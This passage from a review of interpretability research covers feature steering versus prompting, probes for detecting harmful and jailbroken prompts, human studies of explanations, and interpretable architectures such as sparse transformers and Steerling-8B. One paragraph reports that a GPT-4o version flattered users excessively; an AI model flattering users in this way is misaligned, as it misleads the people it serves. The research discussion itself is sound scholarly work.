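| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | Not applicable | 0.914 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as activating the feature supposed to represent it. Even subtracting one average from another worked better than the autoencoders on both tasks. The detection task was probably too easy, because an LLM wrote the examples and a program that only counts words could exploit the LLM's writing habits. But an easy task doesn't explain why features with a matching description did so much worse than word counts.

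Labelled examples raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A feature that reliably responds to a concept may therefore be of little use for steering a model towards it. Wu and colleagues accept that the descriptions were part of the problem. An automated procedure wrote them, and they often named particular words and missed broader ideas.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scored features separately on how well they respond to a concept in the input and how strongly they affect the output. Few features scored high on both. Using only features with a high output score nearly tripled the steering results. At one of the two layers they tested, these features beat every other method that changes activations, and at the other they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score. *Does higher interpretability imply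 better utility?* (2025) reports similar gains from a different way of selecting features, which raised the smaller Gemma model's average score from 0.133 to 0.328.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They matched features to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere got the label "baseball". With labels from several of the sites, steering came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but fell short of prompting. Steering worked nearly as well without the step that checks a feature's effect on the output. Accurate labels based only on what activates a feature can therefore predict its effect on the output, at least in the clearest cases.

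These replies show that *AxBench* underestimated what autoencoder features can do, but not that someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept will find a suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site, so the features partly determined which concepts were tested. The simpler labels also made prompting work better. A more recent paper, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, which suggests there is room for further gains.

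The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the LLM judge gave some answers 0 points for matching the concept, even though they matched it fully. In a small trial, Danish students were more generous than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and don't recommend it for products, but they value it as a test of explanations. If someone labels a feature "baseball" and activating it makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right and doesn't just reflect a quirk of the texts the researchers used to choose it. Prompting is a better way to control a model than steering, but it can't test what a feature means.

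### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 they published mostly negative results. They reasoned that if autoencoders were on the way to making models understandable, the method should already help with some practical task. They tested whether it helped detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

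The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. Some of the new prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. An ordinary probe can use the whole activation vector and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a classifier limited to a few meaningful features to avoid such patterns and do better on the new prompts.

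The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Classifiers based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts well. Classifiers based on about 20 features could, but they were noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

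The features did help the researchers find flaws in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers realized that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. The ordinary probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the final scores understate what the autoencoder contributed. But in a parallel study, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

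Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They based this on their own negative results and several from other groups, including *AxBench*. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring data and forming hypotheses about strange behaviour.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that generalize better to new prompts. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once, in which case a limit of 20 features would make the classifier worse however good the features were. He also thought an ordinary probe should not count as interpretability if nobody examines what it has learned. On this view, the result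 counts more against using interpretability to build classifiers than against autoencoders in particular.

One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. The team partly agrees with Marks, writing in the post that it had become less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should win this comparison. Whoever is right, a company that wants to flag harmful prompts should start with an ordinary probe, which costs less and worked better. A classifier's score can't show whether features help people understand why a model misbehaves.

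### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation can pass every test on the model and still be useless to a doctor or a loan officer. Researchers can find out whether it helps them only by running experiments with people.

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 such experiments from human-computer interaction and information systems. A search of 20 leading journals and conferences for work published between 2000 and May 2025 returned 853 papers. The researchers kept 74 of these and found another 33 by following citations.

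Trust is one of the outcomes researchers measure most often. Many experiments found that explanations increase it, but some found no effect and a few found a decrease, especially when the AI was not very accurate. Most experiments that looked at behaviour found that people accept more of an AI's advice when it comes with an explanation. Only a small portion of the studies measured whether people then did better at their task. Some of these found an improvement, while others found no benefit or worse decisions. Researchers attributed the negative results to information overload, confirmation bias, and explanations that steered people's attention before they had thought about the case.

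Greater acceptance can help or harm, depending on how good the advice is. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model's advice. Without explanations, they accept 70% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. Persuasive explanations raise both figures to 90%:

| Situation | Correct decisions if the model is right 80 times | Correct decisions if the model is right 60 times |
|---|---|---|
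| No explanations | 66 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanations | 74 | 58 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 60 |

In both columns, the explanations make people worse at telling good advice from bad. Their decisions still improve with the more accurate model, because they defer to it more often. But their decisions get worse with the less accurate model, and people who had done slightly better than that model now do worse than it. Researchers who test only an accurate model could therefore conclude that explanations improve decisions, when the explanations have only made people defer more.

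Common measures of reliance don't separate the two effects. "Weight of advice" measures how far someone moves towards the AI's answer. A person who first estimates a price at 100 euros, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is the same whether the true price is 200 or 90. In one of the reviewed experiments, Lee and Chew (2023) counted agreement with right and wrong advice separately and found that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople.

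More detail about how a model works can make an explanation less useful. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), showing people the inner workings of a model did not help them notice its mistakes. Some could predict the model's output but still missed its errors, apparently because they had too much information. A faithful explanation can therefore be unhelpful if it is long or complicated, and the circuits and attribution graphs for LLMs are far more complicated than anything in that experiment.

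Reinhard and colleagues interpret the experiments qualitatively and don't combine their results into an average effect, so the review can't be used to estimate how large the benefits or harms are. Most of the experiments took place online. Many used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, which lets researchers control how often the advice is wrong. But the explanation in a mock-up doesn't describe any real computation, so these experiments can measure how people react to something that looks like an explanation, but not whether they would benefit more from a faithful one. The review also covers older expert systems and recommender systems, whose short explanations differ from the pages of fluent reasoning that an LLM can produce.

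Experiments with people, like tests of steering, need simple baselines. One candidate is a confidence score, which shows users how certain the AI is about an answer. Reinhard and colleagues report that such scores can help people judge when to trust an AI, even though they give no insight into its reasoning. A hospital choosing between a confidence score and an explanation would need an experiment that compares the two on cases where the model is wrong.

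## Why did interpretability research develop apart from work on performance?

Developers can usually make a model more capable without knowing how it works. They change the training data or the design, test the new model on a set of questions, and keep the change if the score rises. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, have often worked on different models, judged results by different standards and, in some cases, published in different places. The separation is only partial, since researchers in many areas of language processing use ideas from interpretability papers, but these papers seem to have had less influence on how people design and train large models.

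### Goals, venues, measures and access

In their mapping study, Cambria and colleagues found some papers that aimed for better results, some that aimed for explanation, and some that aimed for both. In machine learning more widely, performance has been the most common goal. Birhane and colleagues studied which qualities were presented as desirable in 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The papers dated from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that the team annotated more than 3,500 sentences from them. Performance was one of these qualities in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which also lists interpretability among the common ones. The 100 papers all predate ChatGPT, so the figure may not hold for LLM research today.

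*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes sceptics in AI who think performance should come first. They see AI as engineering, which advances through concrete results, and think theory can wait. Potts compares them to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind. Other critics define interpretability as analysis and count any improvement that follows from it as a different kind of work, so by their definition interpretability could never improve a model.

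The evidence on whether interpretability research had separate venues is mixed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) dates the main interpretability workshop in language processing, BlackboxNLP, to 2018 and the interpretability track at the ACL conference to 2020. A separate track does not show that a subject is isolated, since machine translation and summarization have tracks too. ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2025) list interpretability and model analysis among the themes of five panels, at a meeting of about 5,000 people. Mechanistic interpretability had much weaker ties to these conferences when it began.

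Interpretability and performance research differ more clearly in how they measure success. Someone with a new training method can report a benchmark score that everyone can compare with earlier ones. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that authors and reviewers put too much weight on such scores, although many papers also consider secondary qualities, including interpretability. No single score can settle whether an explanation is right, as the tests of circuits showed.

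The two kinds of research also need different access to models. Anyone can measure a closed model's performance by sending it questions, but usually only staff at the company that developed it can look inside it. Other interpretability researchers therefore study open models.

### How other researchers use interpretability

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much interpretability research influences the rest of language-processing research. They analysed citations, ran a survey, and sorted several hundred influential papers by theme. They defined interpretability research broadly, as any work aimed at a deeper understanding of how language-processing systems behave or work inside, including studies of models' limitations and robustness.

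Interpretability research grew quickly even if it was separate from work on performance. The interpretability and analysis track at ACL and EMNLP grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, a 78% increase and the largest of any track that existed throughout the period.

To trace its influence, the researchers started with 9,248 papers that the two conferences published from 2018 to 2023. They added the papers that cited these or were cited by them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. A classifier assigned the added papers to tracks based on their titles and abstracts.

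Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. The measured share is probably too high, because the classifier missed more than half of the interpretability papers in a sample checked by hand, and any citation from a missed paper counts as coming from outside. But the finding also holds within the two conferences, where the researchers knew each paper's track. Of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers there, 846 (37%) came from other interpretability papers and the rest came from outside the subfield. Interpretability work made up 11.2% of the references in LLM-track papers, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

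A citation can be a passing mention, so Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 outside papers that drew heavily on at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed new methods. Some developed better ways of using worked examples in prompts, building on an analysis of how such examples help a model. Others tried to reduce bias and relied on datasets that measure stereotypes. Such a dataset can show that a model is biased without explaining why, so part of this influence comes from defining the subfield broadly enough to include these datasets.

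In the survey, 133 of 138 respondents considered interpretability work important. About 61% of them did not work on it themselves, but many of these still reported that it had influenced them:

| Influence on the respondent's work | Works on interpretability | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Provides new research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

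Most respondents agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not that it would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. Insiders may be better judges because they know the subfield, or outsiders may know only its best papers.

Other results suggest that interpretability research is separate from work on performance. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, which are mostly about influential models, methods and datasets, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Among respondents, 72% considered interpretability very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning. For the engineering of LLMs, 31% said it was not important, the highest share for any of the five areas in the question. Respondents who found interpretability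 of little use to their own work commonly believed that good models require only scale and performance.

### What citations cannot show

Even a citation that marks heavy influence doesn't show what researchers would have done without the earlier paper. They may have had the idea first and found support for it later. Work can also influence researchers without being cited, for example when someone changes an experiment after hearing a talk. Mosbach and colleagues found that researchers cite influential interpretability papers most often as background, but cite the most influential other papers mainly for their methods. But background reading can still affect which methods people try.

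The split of 22 to 28 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If only ten of the 50 papers drew heavily on machine translation research, 22 would be a high number for interpretability. The split also depends on when the papers were published. One of the 50, HotpotQA, a set of questions from 2018, came out two years before the interpretability track existed, when there was far less interpretability research to draw on.

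The biggest gap in the evidence is what happens inside companies. Developers who train commercial models do not publish all their decisions, so a citation graph can't show whether interpretability affected them. The survey doesn't fill this gap. About a fifth of the respondents were researchers in industry, but the largest group, 41%, were doctoral students, and only one respondent was a practitioner who didn't do research. One respondent also pointed out that the survey covered whether interpretability helps, but not whether it helps more than other uses of the same time and money.

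The graph also starts from two language-processing conferences, so it includes little of the interpretability work at general machine learning conferences. It includes even less of the work published only on blogs and forums, where much of mechanistic interpretability began.

### Two communities

Language-processing researchers were analysing neural networks by 2016. They built probes, studied individual neurons and, in some cases, changed activations to test their conclusions. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the term "mechanistic interpretability" came from computer vision, where Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight important pixels. The approach was new in that field. When Olah's former colleagues and others turned to language models in 2021, language-processing researchers already had similar aims and methods.

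Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They often believed that AI could threaten human survival and that understanding the models might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some deliberately kept their distance from performance research and argued against publishing at all, because a better understanding of models could help others build dangerous ones.

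When mechanistic researchers began submitting papers to academic conferences, language-processing researchers accused them of reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. Both sides had a point. Anthropic's work on how pairs of attention heads continue a repeated pattern went beyond earlier studies of single heads. But popular guides started their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss earlier lessons. By 2019, for example, language-processing researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. In 2025, Meloux and colleagues were still warning about explanations of random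 networks.

The two groups have since moved closer together. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, up from 13 in 2023, though still few among the 19,800 that five leading conferences accepted. Some of this growth may be relabeling. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how language-processing researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" as it came to attract students and grants. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* covered circuits along with the older probes and attribution methods, which it said can sometimes replace a mechanistic analysis.

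### Incentives and obstacles

People who build models often ignore both groups of interpretability researchers, and rivalry between the groups can't explain why. Orgad and colleagues (2026) name several causes that affect the whole field. The first is that benchmarks reward performance immediately, while interpretability has no agreed measure of success. Moshkovitz and colleagues also saw this problem in explainable AI. A researcher who describes a new circuit has to choose a test, defend the choice, and persuade others that passing it matters.

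Reviewers also tend to reward new methods over useful ones. A conference can accept a paper with a new interpretability technique and no application, while reviewers may dismiss a successful application as "merely engineering". Orgad and colleagues concede that reviewers in the rest of machine learning have the same preference, so it explains little of the separation by itself. But it does more harm in a field without benchmarks, where nothing else forces researchers to show that a new method is useful.

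Even researchers who want their work to be useful don't always succeed. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues give no other figure for how common the problem is, and this one is hard to generalize from. People submitting to the workshop were presumably trying harder than most to be practical, but its reviewers were probably also stricter about it.

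Many studies use small models and simple tasks, such as predicting one token, while users ask for pages of text or a working program. Belinkov describes the field so far in the same way in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, and hopes that automation will help it scale up. Simple tasks make controlled experiments possible, but a developer has little reason to act on a finding about GPT-2 if nobody has checked it in a model that people use. Outsiders also find the tools difficult because they need to know a model's internals and learn specialized software.

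The last obstacle is that the strongest models are closed, even though safety concerns about them motivate much of the research. Capable open-weight models such as Moonshot's have made this less of a problem, but a model with trillions of parameters is expensive to run and study.

Lack of access can't explain the choices of companies that build the models. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree. OpenAI could examine every weight and activation. But as far as Potts could tell from public information, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions to the model. Analysis of the model's internals, such as its circuits, seems to have played no part. If ordinary testing is quicker and works, developers will use it even when they have full access.

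### Judging research by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues argue that the field lacks evaluation standards more than it lacks methods. They propose judging work by its actionability, meaning whether findings about a model change the decisions people make outside interpretability research. Better performance is only one possible result. A doctor might override a model's recommendation after learning that it relied too heavily on the patient's ethnicity, or a regulator might use an explanation to check compliance.

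Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies an action. It is low for a remark that the results "could inform safety research" and high for a procedure that someone else can carry out. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. For instance, a detailed proposal for speeding up training is concrete but not validated if nobody has tried it.

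One line of research moved from low to high on both dimensions. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described the feed-forward blocks of a transformer as a kind of memory, in which some parameters recognize patterns in the text and others contain the information to add when a pattern appears. The paper recommended no specific action, so there was nothing to validate. Meng and colleagues, among others, later used the idea for model editing, which changes selected weights so that a model gives a different answer about a particular fact, such as who runs a company. These researchers specified and tested the procedure, so Orgad and colleagues rate their work high on both dimensions.

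They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting, as *AxBench* did. Orgad and colleagues add that an effect should carry over to other models and leave unrelated abilities intact.

Actionability has some of the same weaknesses as citations. Few studies can establish what people would have decided without a finding, so it is hard to show that the finding changed their decision. Usefulness is also a poor test of whether an explanation is right. An edit may happen to work even though the account of the network that suggested it is false. A correct account may also reveal a problem that nobody can fix yet. Orgad and colleagues expect an application to provide evidence that a finding reflects how the model works. This is reasonable if the theory predicted the effect in advance, but less so if researchers tried 50 edits and reported the best one.

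The proposal might also narrow the field. If reviewers expect a demonstration in every paper, researchers may choose problems they can solve within a few months, and performance is the easiest to demonstrate because its benchmarks already exist. Orgad and colleagues try to prevent this by saying exploratory work remains valuable and not every paper has to be actionable right away. Reviewers would still need a way to judge exploratory papers.

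### Understanding for its own sake

Several respondents to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues rejected judging interpretability by its effect on other research. "Without it, we're not doing science," wrote one. Another answered, "It's cool! That's enough for me." They also objected that the usual definitions of progress and impact are about performance. If progress means only better models, even a well-supported discovery about how models represent grammar would not count.

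David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, defended this view in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), after *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) called for work that researchers can check against practical tasks on today's models. Venetian glassmakers, Bau writes, sold lenses to people with poor eyesight. Galileo put such lenses into a telescope and impressed the Venetian senate by showing it distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people can take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

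One reader objected that Galileo hoped to settle an old dispute about the place of the Earth and was not idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story is also a selected success. Many other instruments may have revealed nothing, and one famous case can't show how much of a field's effort should go to questions without a known use.

Bau's better argument is that nobody can predict which findings will be useful. For example, the research on feed-forward blocks that later made model editing possible would have failed a strict test of actionability in 2021. Orgad and colleagues use the same example to show that exploratory work can lead to applications, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to reward now. Potts wants both deeper theory and more cases in which interpretability improves a model.

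Curiosity is a good reason to study a question, but the answer still needs to be tested. Reviewers could ask for a comparison with random networks in every exploratory paper, since such a test doesn't require an application.

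## Does interpretability cost performance, or improve it?

Many people in machine learning assume that more accurate models are harder to understand. If so, developers who ignore interpretability are only avoiding a loss of accuracy. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, included a chart of this trade-off in the announcement of its explainable AI programme. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart contains no data and has no units on its axes.

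### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her argument is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. When such data is carefully prepared, she says, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a neural network.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, based on more than 130 pieces of information about them. An algorithm called CORELS found a much shorter model, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The short model may do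 better in practice because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimizes

$$\text{share of cases misclassified by } f \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The formula does contain a trade-off, since a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list that may make more errors. Rudin claims that on data of this kind the list can be very short without losing accuracy.

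Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison with COMPAS is therefore better evidence about secret models than about complex ones. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted new arrests about as well as interpretable ones.

In another of Rudin's cases, interpretability raised accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from messy records, some of them from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

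Rudin considers a rule that would ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how well the interpretable alternative performs.

### Why text is different

For a chatbot, no equally capable interpretable model exists, so the stronger rule would change nothing. Rudin's argument relies on data whose columns are meaningful by themselves, whereas the effect of a word like "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. A language model has to compute useful features from the words, and people struggle to read those features. Its output is also far more complicated than a yes or no. GPT-2 outputs one of 50,257 tokens at every step, and no list of rules short enough for a person to remember could do that well.

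The argument still applies to some uses of LLMs. For example, a bank that uses an LLM to score loan applications from a table of incomes and debts should test whether a few rules would work as well.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy. Researchers can test this weaker claim for language by constraining a neural network so that people can follow more of what it does, then measuring any loss in performance.

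### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imposed the strictest constraint so far. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero, starting with an ordinary network and gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

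The researchers trained the models only on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

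The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its kind. An attention head then finds the mark and copies that information to the end of the string.

The researchers used a second circuit to predict mistakes. It sets how many brackets the model closes by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a long list should dilute the average, so the model would close too few brackets at the end of a nested list. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unknown failure is better evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples that suggested it.

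Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Better software could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones and are unlikely ever to match the best. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 has.

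However, when the researchers widened the network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret.

Sparse models are more promising for research than as products. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of them up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same circuits in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

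### Passing the output through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a milder constraint. The network first scores a text for concepts people have named, and a simple linear layer turns the scores into the output. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built such models to classify text. ChatGPT proposed a few hundred concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for customer reviews. On four datasets, accuracy ranged from 0.55 percentage points below an ordinary fine-tuned model to 0.28 points above it.

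A user can also switch a concept off. Switching off "overpriced" changed the predicted label of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices.

Some of the accuracy Sun and colleagues report may come from neurons that represent more than their names suggest. When making the training labels, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different category from the text. This raised accuracy to the level of the ordinary model, but it also trained the "overpriced" neuron to respond partly to whether a review was negative for any reason.

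Writing text is harder, because no list of named concepts contains everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer of unnamed units and trained it to hold no information about the named concepts. They compared the resulting model with an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 of the same size, eight billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which here indicates how poorly another language model predicts the generated text, so lower is better.

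| Dataset | Named concepts | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 84.70 | 116.22 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 6.62 | 13.03 |
| News articles | 4 | 12.52 | 18.25 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 41.50 | 37.59 |

Sun and colleagues regard these perplexity values as similar, since text that isn't fluent can have a perplexity of about 500. But the concept model did worse on three of the four datasets, and its perplexity almost doubled on Yelp reviews. It also had at most 14 named concepts, so the generated text must have depended mostly on the layer without named concepts.

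*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reports a better result for models that generate protein sequences. The models used over 700 concepts and had up to three billion parameters, and their perplexity was comparable to that of ordinary models. This approach requires training data labelled with concepts, and nobody had such labels for ordinary text on a large scale.

### Steerling-8B

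Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, produced the labels automatically. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) assembled 33,732 named concepts and trained a classifier to mark them in about 11 billion passages. They used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right.

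Just before the output, the model splits its final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last step is linear, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

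The sum is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever is left over, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The sum also leaves out how the 32 layers before it computed which concepts were active. If the concept "heart disease" raised the score of a drug's name, a doctor could not tell from the sum what in the patient's record had activated the concept.

The share of the output that goes through the concepts is more informative. In the base model, before training to follow instructions, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to the scores. Madsen and colleagues tested removing the remainder in a smaller model, so that everything had to go through concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from about 36% to 31% (guessing gives 25%), and they kept the remainder.

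In its February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs also says the model can trace any token to its training data. According to the technical paper, this tracing is a search for similar passages and does not estimate which ones caused the output.

To measure how the design affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using fixed amounts of computing power. They conclude that the module causes a small drop in performance that stays constant with scale. Performance improved faster with computing power in the models with the module, but the researchers attribute this partly to a handicap in the smallest ones. The module makes up 89% of the parameters in a network with a ten-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Performance will improve quickly as that handicap shrinks, even if a gap remains. The tests also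 covered only about a 50-fold range of computing power, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much as the largest of them.

Nobody has trained a version of Steerling-8B without the module, so its scores can only be compared with those of other models. The base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size, trained with two to 16 times as much computing power, average 57.8%. The gap is wider after training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B scoring 33.6% and five other models trained this way averaging 45.4%. Part of the gap comes from using less computing power and part from ordinary mistakes, such as including too little mathematics and code in the first stage of training, but it is unknown how much is due to interpretability.

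The design should at least make the model easy to steer, since each concept has its own vector that a user can strengthen. An early version scored 1.020 when steered and 1.156 when prompted instead, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Special training later raised the steered score to 1.148, still slightly below the prompted score. *AxBench* also found prompting hard to beat.

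In these experiments, the extra computing power needed depended on how much of the network the constraint covered. Sparse weights simplify every layer but require at least 100 times the computing power. A concept layer near the output requires far less, but it leaves most of the network's computation as opaque as before.

### Explanations as training material

Researchers can use explanations to improve a model's answers instead of constraining the model. Cambria and colleagues describe an early example from 2022. Li and colleagues used a large model to write explanations, then trained smaller models on both the explanations and the answers. The smaller models became better at reasoning tasks. One likely reason is that a worked explanation contains much more information than a one-letter answer.

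AMPLIFY, which Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, does something similar with prompts. It uses an attribution method to find the words that most influenced a small model's predictions, then adds these words to worked examples in a larger model's prompt as clues to the right answer. Krishna and colleagues reported that accuracy rose by about 10% to 25% on a range of tasks.

Neither method shows how the improved model works. In AMPLIFY, the attributions describe the small model, not the large one that gives the answers. In Li's experiments, the explanations serve as teaching material, and they can be useful for that whether or not they describe the large model's own computation. Cambria and colleagues also note Ye and Durrett's finding that explanations in a prompt often do not improve results significantly.

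As of 2026, training on written reasoning is a standard way to make models more capable. These gains show that explanations are useful for training, but they don't show that models have become more explainable, since the written reasoning may still misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Reviews that count such work as interpretability research overstate how much researchers have learned about models.

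### Methods based on findings about internals

In the other kind of improvement, researchers learn something about a network and use it to design a method. Model editing is the best-known case. It builds on the idea that feed-forward blocks work like a memory, in which a matrix $W$ turns a pattern $k$, such as the name of a company, into associated content $v = Wk$. To change who the model thinks runs the company, Meng and colleagues compute new content $v^*$ that leads to the new name, then replace $W$ with

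$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,c^\top}{c^\top k}, \qquad c = C^{-1}k$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes patterns in other text, and including it keeps changes to unrelated facts small. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model on sentences that state the new fact, and might change much else in the model.

The success of an edit doesn't prove the theory behind it. Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the layers where a fact seemed to be stored, but Hase and colleagues later found that this location was a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. An edit may also leave related answers unchanged, such as where the company's new head went to university. Orgad and colleagues consider targeted repairs one of the most useful products of interpretability research, but in 2026 they described them as not yet fully practical.

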